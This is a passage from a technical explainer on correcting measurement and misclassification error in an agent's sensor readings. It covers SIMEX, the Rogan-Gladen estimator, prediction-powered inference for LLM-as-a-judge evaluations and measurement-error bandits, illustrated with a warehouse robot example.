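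Suppose the robot collected its records with the dirty lens, which has an error variance of 4. The slopes at the three noise levels are then 1.000, 0.667 and 0.500, and the quadratic gives 1.5, which recovers only half of the lost slope.

The true curve bends more sharply as it approaches −1, but a quadratic bends by the same amount everywhere. The gap is wider for the dirty lens because the extrapolation has to remove more error. Removing all of it would cut the variance of the readings from 8 to 4, compared with 5 to 4 for the clean lens. Stefanski and Cook found that quadratics often undercorrect in regression, and that a wider range of noise levels makes this worse. With the clean lens and noise levels of 0, 2 and 4, for example, the estimate falls from 1.943 to 1.905.

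A better curve solves the problem here. The reciprocals of the dirty-lens slopes are 1, 1.5 and 2, which lie on a straight line that reaches 0.5 at −1, so the slope is exactly 2. But this curve is right only because the rule is linear and has one noisy input. Shaw and Shepherd point out that in most other settings the analyst has to estimate the form of the curve. Guolo chose the quadratic because it is numerically more stable than the alternatives.

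Engineers can test a curve by fitting a quadratic to the slopes at noise levels 1, 2 and 3, then comparing its value at 0 with the slope they observed there. For the clean lens, the quadratic gives 1.571 instead of 1.600. For the dirty lens, it gives 0.9 instead of 1.0, so it will probably fall well short at −1. A curve that passes this test may still be inaccurate at −1.

SIMEX makes the bias much smaller, but with a large data set, the remaining bias still makes the robot confident in the wrong slope. With 10,000 stops and a known error variance, the clean-lens estimate of 1.943 has a standard error of about 0.012, which gives a 95% interval from 1.92 to 1.97. Intervals calculated this way would almost never contain the true slope. With 500 stops, they would contain it about 82% of the time.

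Undercorrecting can help when data are scarce, because a full correction also magnifies random error. With 50 stops, the average squared error is roughly 0.033 for the quadratic and 0.036 for the moment correction.

Guolo tested SIMEX on small samples, using simulated meta-analyses that combined 10 to 50 medical studies. Its confidence intervals tended to have coverage closer to 95% than those from other corrections, although its estimates had larger standard errors. SIMEX also produced a result in every run, while some of the other corrections failed in about 15% of runs in the hardest setting.

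### What the added noise has to imitate

Carroll, Ruppert and colleagues write in the textbook chapter *Simulation Extrapolation* that SIMEX suits any problem in which a computer can simulate the process that generates the error. This makes it attractive for cameras and lidar, since engineers already simulate blur, rain and missed detections. But they must know the error well enough to simulate it. According to Villarini et al. (2023), the user must know its mean, variance and distribution in advance. The usual version of SIMEX assumes normally distributed errors, but *Nonparametric Simulation Extrapolation for Measurement Error Models* (Spicker, Wallace and Yi, 2021) introduces one that does not.

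The errors should also be independent from case to case. Wu, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment*, recommend SIMEX and regression calibration for such errors. They recommend other methods when many cases share large errors, such as those from an uncalibrated instrument. If the robot's camera is slightly tilted and misjudges every load in the same direction, extrapolating the random noise to zero won't correct the error caused by the tilt.

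Even where both methods seem suitable, they can disagree. Wu and colleagues list a study of radiation dose and deaths from solid cancers in which regression calibration raised the estimated effect by 7% and SIMEX raised it by 38%. Nobody knows the true effect, so we can't tell from this comparison which correction was better.

An agent usually has many noisy inputs, and SIMEX has had little testing under those conditions. Shaw and Shepherd had data on mothers and children with up to 18 error-prone inputs and an error-prone outcome, and they found no ready-made SIMEX algorithm or software for that case. The simulated errors might have to be correlated in the same way as the real ones, and the right extrapolation curve would be hard to derive.

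Researchers have made more progress with readings in sequence, where each noisy observation helps to predict the next. *Novel SIMEX algorithm for autoregressive models to estimate AGN variability* (Elorrieta, Palma and colleagues, 2025) adapts SIMEX to estimate how quickly the brightness of a galaxy's core becomes unrelated to its past values. In simulations, this version had 30% to 90% less bias than standard methods.

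### Categories, and extrapolation without simulation

When readings are categories rather than numbers, misclassification SIMEX (MC-SIMEX) adds more error by randomly changing some of the recorded categories, using the probabilities in the confusion matrix.

Suppose the robot's camera labels crates as fragile or sturdy. Half are fragile, and the camera mislabels 10% of each kind. In transport, 30% of fragile crates and 10% of sturdy ones suffer damage, a difference of 20 percentage points. But each labelled group includes some crates of the other kind, so the damage rates by label are 28% and 12%, a difference of 16 points.

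Applying the same errors to the labels a second time leaves 18% of them wrong and shrinks the difference to 12.8 points. A third round shrinks it to 10.24. One, two and three rounds of error correspond to the first, second and third powers of the confusion matrix, and λ extra rounds correspond to the power 1 + λ. At λ = −1 the power is zero, so the matrix is the identity and every category is read correctly. Extrapolating a quadratic through the three differences to λ = −1 gives 19.84 points, very close to the true 20. If the camera mislabelled 30% of the crates, the same calculation would give only 15.7.

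Noise levels between whole numbers require fractional powers. Half a round of misreading mislabels about 5.3% of crates, and applying it twice gives the full 10%. Some matrices have fractional powers with negative entries, which can't be probabilities, so analysts must leave those levels out.

*Smiles in Profiles* (2022) applies MC-SIMEX to features that a machine-learning perception model had produced for an online marketplace, using error rates from an audit. The estimated effects of several features, including smiling and youth, shrank smoothly as the simulated errors increased. This suggests that errors already in the features had made the original estimates too small.

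The crate example needed no simulation because multiplying matrices gives the average result directly. Zhao and Wang (2026) use the same idea in *Simulation-free extrapolation for misspecified models induced by categorizing an error-prone continuous covariate*. Their method, SIMFEX, is for studies that sort people into groups by a noisy measurement. It estimates the confusion matrix and the true size of each group from repeated readings. It fits the outcome model only once, then calculates the average outcome in each group at every noise level and extrapolates as usual. In their simulations, SIMFEX greatly reduced the bias, and its intervals had coverage generally close to the intended level. The calculated averages are exact in the basic case but only approximate when, for example, a logistic model also includes other inputs.

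Moderate noise can cause many errors when data are sorted into categories. Zhao and Wang estimate that when one day's diet is used to sort people into fifths by usual fat intake, about 37% of those in the top and bottom fifths are misclassified, as are more than 70% of those in each of the three middle fifths.

Inverting a known confusion matrix could also correct for the misreading, but Zhao and Wang warn that this approach can magnify random error and produce impossible results, such as a probability above 1.

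Simulation-free versions exist for numerical readings too. *Extrapolation Estimation for Nonparametric Regression with Measurement Error* (2021) reports accuracy comparable to SIMEX's with much less computing time. When the measurement error was very small, the uncorrected fit sometimes beat both.

### The blinded comparison

Statisticians did not expect SIMEX to do especially well on curved relationships. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (Sedki, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the blinded study that Thiébaut and colleagues designed. One team generated data from five curves: J-shaped, straight, flat until a low threshold, flat until a high threshold, and levelling off. Other teams tried to recover the curves without knowing their shapes, the true input values or the distribution of the errors.

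The final analysis covered 1,500 data sets with 2,000 to 30,000 people each. The outcome was yes or no, and the single input had classical error with a variance either half that of the true values or equal to it. A second reading was available for 250 or 750 people. The teams combined several corrections with four kinds of flexible curve, making 23 methods in all. They added one kind of curve, natural splines, after the blinding ended.

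Pointwise SIMEX was the most accurate approach. It extrapolates the fitted curve's height separately at each input value, instead of extrapolating the curve's coefficients. The table gives the typical squared error, multiplied by 1,000, for methods that used penalised splines, a kind of smooth curve. The Bayesian method treats the true inputs as unknowns and estimates them together with the curve.

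| Method | J-shaped | Straight | Low threshold | High threshold | Levelling off | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True inputs, no error | 5.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Pointwise SIMEX | 5.9 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| Regression calibration | 85.7 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 26.5 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| Bayesian (log-odds scale) | 36.2 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 15.8 | 24.1 | 14.2 |
| Multiple imputation | 33.5 | 10.8 | 12.7 | 21.9 | 28.2 | 19.5 |

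SIMEX was far ahead on the J-shaped and high-threshold curves. Regression calibration nearly matched it on the straight line and beat it on the curve that levels off. The type of curve fitted to the data also mattered. Bayesian methods with unpenalised splines did worst, with overall scores of 79 and 167.

Sedki and colleagues expected the Bayesian methods and multiple imputation to rank first and SIMEX last, and they are still investigating why the order was different. Undercorrection may partly explain it, since squared error penalises instability as well as bias, and a partial correction can be more stable than a full one. That would also make the ranking consistent with the example of the robot's dirty lens, where the quadratic extrapolation recovered only half of the lost slope.

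The study compared the corrections with each other and with error-free data, but not with an uncorrected fit, so it doesn't show how much each one helped. It also didn't test coverage, so an agent could get a more accurate curve from SIMEX and still be too confident in it.

### Running it on a trained policy

No published study appears to have tested SIMEX on a neural network policy or on any policy trained by reinforcement learning. The closest work is in medicine, where *Generalizations to Corrections of Measurement Error Effects for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* applies SIMEX and regression calibration to learned rules that choose a patient's treatment from error-prone measurements. *Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Replicated Observations Available for Error-prone Covariates* (Liu and He, 2024) addresses the same problem for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible action. Hu,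 Ke and Liu (2020) use neural networks on noisy inputs in *Measurement error models*, but they infer the true inputs instead of extrapolating.

For a policy, the procedure would be:

1. Build a simulation of the sensor's error and check it against a validation sample.
2. Choose noise levels, such as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the existing error variance.
3. At each level, degrade the training readings and train a new policy from scratch. Repeat with different simulated errors and different starting weights.
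4. Record each policy's success rate with a sensor degraded to the same level. Alternatively, record the action values it calculates for a fixed set of test inputs.
5. Average the results at each level, fit a curve and read it at −1.

With the conventional settings, this would take 800 training runs beyond those on the original data, which is easy for a regression but impractical for most large networks.

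It is much cheaper to keep one trained network and only degrade its sensor during tests, but this answers a different question. The robot's braking rule shows the difference. Below is the variance of its prediction errors, first for the existing rule with its slope fixed at 1.6 and then for a rule refitted at each noise level:

| Added noise (λ) | Fixed rule | Refitted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.20 | 4.20 |
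| 1 | 6.76 | 6.33 |
| 2 | 9.32 | 7.86 |
| −1, from a quadratic | 1.64 | 1.46 |
| −1, true value | 1.64 | 1.00 |

The fixed rule's result of 1.64 is exactly the variance the existing rule would have with a perfect sensor. But that rule would still discount every reading as if it were noisy. A rule trained on exact weights would do better, with a variance of 1.00, and only refitting can estimate that. Re-running the fixed rule also can't estimate the true effect of weight, because the rule's slope stays at 1.6 however much noise the engineers add.

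Success rates can't exceed 100%, but an extrapolation can. If a policy succeeds in 90%, 80% and 75% of trials at added noise levels of 0, 1 and 2, a quadratic predicts 105% at −1, which represents a perfect sensor. Extrapolating the log-odds instead keeps the estimate below 100%, at about 97%. Sudden failures are harder to handle. A policy might tolerate added noise up to a point and then break down, with success rates of 99%, 98% and 90%. The quadratic then predicts 93% for a perfect sensor, which is lower than the 99% the policy already achieves with its noisy one.

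Stefanski and Cook's proof does not cover such cases. It requires very smooth functions, and a policy may switch abruptly from driving to braking. They also tested SIMEX on one function that fails their condition, x / (1 + e^−x), which many neural networks now use as a building block called SiLU. SIMEX still had less bias than the two alternatives they tried. This is mildly encouraging, but a trained policy combines thousands or millions of such units.

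The agent should base its action confidence on its success rate with the sensor it has, even if the extrapolation to zero error is good. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time with its present camera and the curve gives 97% at zero error, the agent should still expect to succeed 90% of the time. Engineers can use the 97% to estimate how much they could gain from a perfect sensor and a policy retrained to use it.

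## Correcting for misclassified objects and events

Many of an agent's readings are categories, as when a detector reports that someone is in the way or labels an object as a cyclist. Engineers who know how often the detector makes each kind of mistake can work out how often its target really occurs. But an agent usually needs to know how likely a particular alarm is to be right, which takes a different calculation.

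### From the alarm rate to the true rate

Suppose a warehouse robot repeatedly checks the aisle ahead for people. Its detector has a sensitivity of 0.90, meaning that it sounds an alarm in 90% of checks when someone is there. Its specificity is 0.95, meaning that it stays silent in 95% of checks when the aisle is empty. These two numbers fill the confusion matrix:

| | Person in aisle | Empty aisle |
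|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| No alarm | 0.10 | 0.95 |

If someone is in the aisle in 2% of checks, then 10,000 checks include 200 with a person and 9,800 without. The detector sounds 180 correct alarms and 490 false ones, so its alarm rate is 6.7%. In general:

alarm rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from screening tests:

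true rate = (alarm rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the alarm rate minus the 5% that would occur if the aisle were always empty. The denominator is the Youden index, J, which is 0.85 here. We divide by J because each percentage-point increase in how often someone is in the aisle raises the alarm rate by only 0.85 points. The result is (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.02, which matches the true rate of 2%.

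With more than two categories, there is one equation for each. Suppose another robot's camera sorts road users into three groups, with these probabilities:

| Label | True pedestrian | True cyclist | True vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Cyclist | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Vehicle | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.96 |

If the true shares are 20%, 5% and 75%, the camera reports 19%, 8.5% and 72.5%. The reported shares equal the matrix multiplied by the true shares, so multiplying the reported shares by the inverse matrix recovers the true ones. (MC-SIMEX avoids the inversion by extrapolating.)

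With every extra category, there are more error rates to estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated 1,000 papers with six possible review scores and a judge that favoured the middle ones. The judge gave "weak accept" to 312 papers on average, when the true number was 250. The correction reduced the average to 265, but the corrected estimate's standard error was about five times that of the raw count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest merging rare categories when there are too few labelled examples.

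### How far to believe one alarm

Of the robot's 670 alarms, 180 are correct, so a single alarm is right only 27% of the time. This is Bayes' rule:

P(person | alarm) = sensitivity × true rate / alarm rate = 0.018 / 0.067 = 0.27

A robot that used the detector's sensitivity as its confidence would be 90% sure. The detector's overall accuracy of 94.9% is just as misleading. It is high mainly because most aisles are empty, and a detector that never sounded would be right in 98% of checks.

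The same detector's alarms are more likely to be right in a busier place. If someone is in the aisle in 10% of checks, an alarm is right 67% of the time. Using Bayes' rule to judge a single alarm therefore requires an estimate of how often someone is there, which the corrected rate provides. If the robot used its raw alarm rate of 6.7% as the true rate, it would calculate a 56% chance that an alarm is right, about twice the correct figure.

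A 27% chance of hitting someone may be enough reason to brake. A second alarm would raise that probability, but by less than it seems to if the same false alarm can persist from one image to the next.

### Where the correction breaks down

Suppose dust lowers the specificity to 0.90 and nobody notices. The alarm rate rises to 11.6%, and the correction, still using 0.95, gives (0.116 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 7.8% instead of the true 2%. The robot also calculates a 60% chance that a given alarm is right, when the actual chance has fallen from 27% to 16%. As with the rangefinder that overstated distances, more data makes the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

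Sometimes the correction gives an impossible result. An alarm rate of 3%, for example, would give a corrected rate of −2.4%, because a detector with a specificity of 0.95 should sound in about 5% of checks even if nobody is ever there. This may be chance if there were only a few checks, but over many checks it is evidence that the assumed error rates are wrong. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) advise that a sensitivity analysis leave out combinations of sensitivity and specificity that give impossible results.

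Their example shows how much a correction can depend on a few validated cases. In an East African study, 12 of 225 pregnant women and girls (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In the validation data, the test had a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, and correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. But the specificity came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive, and the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, likewise criticize COVID-19 surveys that treat a test's error rates as certain.

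The correction also becomes unstable when J is near 0, because dividing by J magnifies every error in the numerator. An error of one percentage point in the alarm rate becomes 1.2 points in the corrected rate at J = 0.85, and 20 points at J = 0.05. At J = 0, the alarm rate is the same whatever the true rate is, so it can't be used to estimate the true rate.

Differential error distorts comparisons even when the average error rates are right. Suppose the robot divides its time equally between a clean hall, where the specificity is 0.95, and a dusty one, where it is 0.90. In both halls, people are in the aisle in 2% of checks. If the engineers use the average specificity of 0.925, the corrected rates are −1% for the clean hall and 5% for the dusty one. The average is still 2%, but the robot would wrongly conclude that people are more common in the dusty hall.

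The solution is to correct each condition separately, which requires error rates for each. *From Alarms to Probabilities* does this for human reviewers who checked vibration alarms from industrial machines. It assumes a false-positive rate of 5% to 10% for groups of clear-cut recordings and 15% to 30% for a group with many hard ones. In a blind test on the hardest cases, the false-positive rate was 58%.

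### Language models as judges

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same correction to language models that judge other models' answers. A verdict of "correct" is like a detector's alarm, and the true rate is the share of answers that people would call correct. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Its raw scores are too high for models that are right less than 75% of the time, and too low for better ones.

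An interval for the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in its scores. The standard approximation is:

variance = [A(1 − A)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here A is the alarm rate in n unlabelled cases, r is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity. The validation sample contains m₁ cases where the object or event is present and m₀ where it is absent. With 10,000 unlabelled checks and exactly known error rates, the robot's 95% interval for r would run from 1.4% to 2.6%. If the engineers estimated the error rates from 500 validation cases of each kind, the interval would run from 0% to 4.3%.

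This formula can fail in small samples. For example, if a detector makes no mistakes in 30 validation cases, the formula would show no uncertainty about its error rate. Lee and colleagues therefore use an adjusted version that adds one right and one wrong verdict to each validation group, and about two positive and two negative verdicts to the unlabelled data. This version also shifts the interval's centre slightly and cuts the interval off at 0 and 1. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that several older intervals treat the error rates as known, and that Rogan and Gladen's own interval, which doesn't, performs poorly.

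Human labels are expensive, so it matters which cases people label. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten cases of each kind, then aim for this ratio:

m₀ / m₁ = (1/A − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)]

For the robot, the ratio is about 10 to 1. Splitting 1,000 labels this way instead of equally narrows the interval to 0.3–3.7%. Most aisles are empty, so an error in the specificity matters much more than an error in the sensitivity.

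In their simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones, the adjusted intervals had coverage close to 95% at every true accuracy. Intervals around the raw scores had almost no coverage except at a few values. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and coverage was 95% to 99%.

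People can also use their own labels to estimate the rate directly, without a judge. On Chatbot Arena, this direct estimate was more precise than the corrected estimate for all seven judges tested. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, each must be at least about 85% for the corrected estimate to be more precise, even in the best case, where the true rate is near 50%. One judge met this condition on an easier benchmark.

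Impossible values are also common in this work. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected judge scores exceeded 100%. For 28 of them, the entire confidence interval was above 100%, which makes random error an unlikely explanation. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on a film data set from only three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates for that data set were negative.

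### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity. It starts with the rate in a labelled random sample and adjusts it using the unlabelled data:

estimate = true rate in labelled sample + λ × (alarm rate in unlabelled data − alarm rate in labelled sample)

Basic PPI sets λ to 1. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so it gives little weight to a poor detector. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples basic PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimator whenever the judge is imperfect. It also proves that for yes-or-no verdicts PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be.

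For the robot, with 1,000 randomly chosen checks labelled and 10,000 unlabelled, their formulas give these 95% intervals around the true 2%:

| Method | Interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | ± 0.87 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ± 1.70 |
| Basic PPI | ± 1.45 |
| PPI++ | ± 0.77 |

Two of the three corrections do worse than ignoring the detector and using the labels alone. The third, PPI++, gives the detector's alarms a weight of only 0.24 and does slightly better than that baseline.

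The gap widens with weaker judges. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. When people had labelled only 1% of the data, the Rogan-Gladen estimates were also noticeably biased. On real votes between pairs of models, with about 40 to 50 labels per pair, the 90% intervals from Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 percentage points wide. They always contained the true value, but were so wide that they gave almost no information about which model people preferred. PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and had close to the intended coverage.

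The Rogan-Gladen estimator has an advantage over PPI when the labelled sample comes from somewhere else, provided sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places. Suppose the engineers label checks from a warehouse where someone is in the aisle 10% of the time. For the robot's own warehouse, basic PPI then gives 3.2% and PPI++ about 6%, while Rogan-Gladen still gives 2%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where only the true rate differed between the two samples.

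### Reusing one validation sample

If a judge's error rates are the same for every model, engineers can measure them on one model's answers and use them for all the others. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what happens when they are not the same:

bias = [r × change in sensitivity − (1 − r) × change in specificity] / J

Here r is the true rate and J comes from the old validation sample. For the dusty detector, the error is 0.98 × 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.8 percentage points, so the robot estimated 7.8% instead of 2%.

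Fiedler tested this on exam questions that two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had answered. The judge saw each model's reasoning without its final answer. In biology, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. But one judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. These were the estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
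|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Reusing Qwen's error rates made the wrong answer larger and made it look certain. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval still missed the true value.

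Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a comparison. These checks gave a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference included zero. Even so, the shared correction in mathematics put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied. An interval that includes zero on a small sample therefore doesn't show that sharing a correction between models is safe.

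The same problem arises when one model answers different kinds of prompt. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examines an automatic scorer that looked for unsupported claims in answers about invented films, cities and scientists. Its F1 score over all prompts was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% between types of prompt, though the samples were too small to rule out chance. On 300 matched cases, the scorer's labels gave a rate of unsupported claims 9.3 points higher when the user expressed certainty than when the prompt was neutral. With reference labels from a second language model, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero.

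Crayton also tried correcting each type of prompt separately, using 48 labelled answers per type. In another comparison, this reduced the difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Labelling the matched cases directly gave a difference of 7.0 points and a much narrower interval.

Raw verdicts can also mislead when a judge agrees closely with people. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect. Arawjo's software applies PPI to these tests and requires at least 15 human labels to do so.

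### When an agent checks its own perception

An agent might use a second model to check its camera readings and treat the share that pass as its accuracy. Suppose this checker passes 90% of correct readings and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If the agent's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, the pass rate falls only from 87% to 60%. The raw pass rate therefore understates the decline, and it is higher than the agent's true accuracy when perception is poor.

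The Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the 50% as long as the checker's error rates haven't changed. But if the checker uses the same camera, the problem that causes wrong readings may also change those rates. If the checker now rejects only 40% of wrong readings, the pass rate is 75%. The correction with the old error rates also gives 75%, so the agent would report that 75% of its readings are correct when only 50% are.

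Engineers can guard against this by regularly having a person, or a sensor that doesn't share the camera's faults, label a random sample of current readings. The labels alone give an unbiased estimate of accuracy, and PPI++ can make that estimate more precise if the checker's outputs help predict the labels. The labels also show whether the checker's sensitivity and specificity have changed.

If engineers only need to know whether accuracy is acceptable, they can convert their limit on wrong readings into a limit on the checker's rejections instead of correcting the pass rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this for tests of a language model's failure rate. If at most 10% of the agent's readings may be wrong, the original checker should reject at most 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 16% of them. This avoids the impossible values that correction can produce, but the new limit still depends on the checker's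 current error rates and needs a margin for their uncertainty.

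## When the agent's choices depend on the misread input

The moment correction assumes that the errors in a set of readings average out to zero. An agent can break this assumption by acting on those readings. If a robot uses one kind of braking whenever a load looks heavy, its records of that braking will include too many loads that only looked heavy. A correction that works on the full set of records can then mislead the robot about which kind of braking is better.

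### How acting on a reading selects its errors

Suppose the warehouse robot has two braking modes that perform identically. As before, the true slope is 2, and the true weights and the camera's errors are normally distributed with variances of 4 and 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, we now measure weights and distances as differences from their averages, so the line relating them passes through zero. The robot uses mode 1 when the camera's reading is more than one standard deviation (2.24 kilograms) above average, and mode 2 otherwise.

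For a line through zero, the moment correction is:

corrected slope = average of W × Y / (average of W² − error variance)

Over all stops, this gives 8 / (5 − 1) = 2, which is correct. For each mode separately, it gives:

mode 1: 20.201 / (12.626 − 1) = 1.74

mode 2: 5.699 / (3.562 − 1) = 2.22

With 10,000 stops, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.43 to 0.54, so the robot would be nearly certain of a difference that doesn't exist.

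The correction fails because it subtracts the same error variance, 1, in both modes. Readings above the threshold are 0.68 kilograms too high on average, since overestimating a load makes its reading more likely to cross the threshold. The right amount to subtract is the average product of reading and error, which is 2.53 in mode 1 and 0.71 in mode 2. It equals 1 only when averaged over all stops. If the robot also fits an intercept, the correction gives a negative variance in mode 1, because the readings there have a variance of only 0.995.

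The false difference can hide a real one. If mode 1 were actually worse for heavy loads, with a slope of 2.2, the estimates would be 1.91 and 2.22, and the robot would go on using the worse mode for its heaviest loads. The size of the mistake also depends on the robot's rule for switching modes. If it had switched at the average weight, both estimates would have been right.

Ordinary regression gives a slope of 1.6 in both modes, so a robot that had left its slopes uncorrected would have seen no difference. The slopes match because the robot chose the mode from the reading alone, so a given reading implies the same expected weight in either mode. Regression calibration, which replaces every reading W with the expected weight, 0.8 × W, works for the same reason and gives a slope of 2 in both modes. But the factor of 0.8 depends on the mix of loads, so if that mix keeps changing, the robot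 needs a correction that relies only on the camera's error variance.

### Weighting by the probability of the action

*Online learning in bandits with predicted context* (Guo, Xu and Murphy, 2023) provides such a correction for contextual bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly sees some information, picks an action and learns the reward for that action only. One of its motivating cases is a study of people quitting smoking, in which a model estimated stress from wearable sensors and a second algorithm used the estimates to make decisions.

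They weight each case by the inverse of the probability of the action taken. With one input and a constant error variance, the estimator simplifies to:

slope for an action = sum of (W × Y / p) / [sum of (W² / p) − T × error variance]

The sums cover only the steps on which the agent took that action. Here p is the probability that the agent takes the action given the reading, and T is the total number of steps, including those on which it took other actions. With several inputs, W² and the error variance become matrices.

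The weights work only if the robot explores, so suppose it uses the mode its rule indicates 90% of the time and the other mode 10% of the time. In 10,000 stops, about 1,587 loads read above the threshold, and the robot uses mode 1 for 1,428 of them. The other 8,413 read below it, and the robot uses mode 1 for 841 of those. Dividing the two mode 1 counts by 0.9 and 0.1 restores the original 1,587 and 8,413. The weighted records for mode 1 now have the same mix of readings as the whole set, so subtracting an error variance of 1 is correct again.

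| Method | Slope in mode 1 | Slope in mode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Moment correction, no exploration | 1.74 | 2.22 |
| Moment correction, 10% exploration | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Weighted correction, 10% exploration | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Exploration barely helps if the records aren't weighted. The weights are useless without exploration, because a robot that never uses mode 1 for light-looking loads has no records of doing so to weight.

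If the robot rarely explores, the estimate is unstable because a few records get very large weights. With 10,000 stops, the standard error of the slope for mode 1 is about 0.019 if the robot picks modes at random, 0.034 with 10% exploration and 0.105 with 1%.

### Assumptions and regret

Guo and colleagues build this estimator into an algorithm called MEB (Measurement Error Bandit):

1. Explore for a warm-up period.
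2. Estimate a slope for each action with the weighted correction.
3. Apply the slopes to the current reading and find the action with the highest predicted reward.
4. Take that action most of the time and another with a small probability, and record the probability used.
5. Observe the reward and return to step 2.

The reward must be linear in the true state. The readings must be right on average, with an error variance that the engineers know or can estimate, but the errors can otherwise have any distribution. The true states must vary enough to identify the slopes, but they don't have to come from a fixed distribution, which is an advantage over regression calibration.

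A much stronger assumption is that the error never changes which action looks best to an agent that knows the true slopes. If one action suits positive states and the other suits negative ones, the error must always be smaller than the state. A weaker version allows an average of at most one exception in the whole run. Normally distributed errors usually violate both versions.

Under these assumptions, Guo and colleagues bound the algorithm's regret, which is the total reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the true states and slopes. Over T steps, the regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the average loss per step therefore shrinks by a factor of 10 between 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps. The algorithm achieves this by exploring less over time, with probability T^(−1/3) by step T. If the algorithm and the agent it is compared with must both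 always explore at some fixed rate, the bound improves to about √T. Guo and colleagues leave open whether T^(2/3) is the best possible rate.

Standard algorithms can do much worse, even when no error is large enough to change the best action. Guo and colleagues give an example with two inputs whose errors are correlated. In it, UCB and Thompson sampling learned the wrong slopes and kept losing reward at a steady rate for all 10,000 steps.

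### Two simulations

The first simulation used an artificial problem with five inputs, 50,000 steps and 20% exploration. The table shows the average regret per step, with ranges across three levels of reward noise. "Unweighted correction" is the same algorithm with the ordinary moment correction.

| Error variance | Thompson sampling | UCB | Unweighted correction | MEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.047–0.048 | 0.046–0.048 | 0.038–0.039 | 0.026–0.027 |
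| 1.0 | 0.71–0.77 | 0.65–0.72 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.20–0.22 |
| 2.0 | 1.20–1.49 | 1.33–1.50 | 0.58–0.63 | 0.36–0.42 |

MEB beat the competing algorithms every time, but they were at a disadvantage because they fitted lines through zero, although the inputs averaged 1. Because all the variables were normally distributed, ordinary regression with an intercept would have learned the best use of each reading. At an error variance of 1, the simulation's settings imply that this regression would eventually have a regret of about 0.14 per step, which is lower than MEB's. An agent that, like MEB, applied its slopes to the raw readings would have a regret of about 0.15 even if it knew the true slopes.

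The second simulation used data from HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests physical activity. The algorithm decided when to send a suggestion, and the reward was the logarithm of the user's step count over the next 30 minutes. Guo and colleagues added error to one input, a measure of how many suggestions the user had recently received. That input depends on earlier actions, which violates an assumption of bandit problems. They included it to test robustness.

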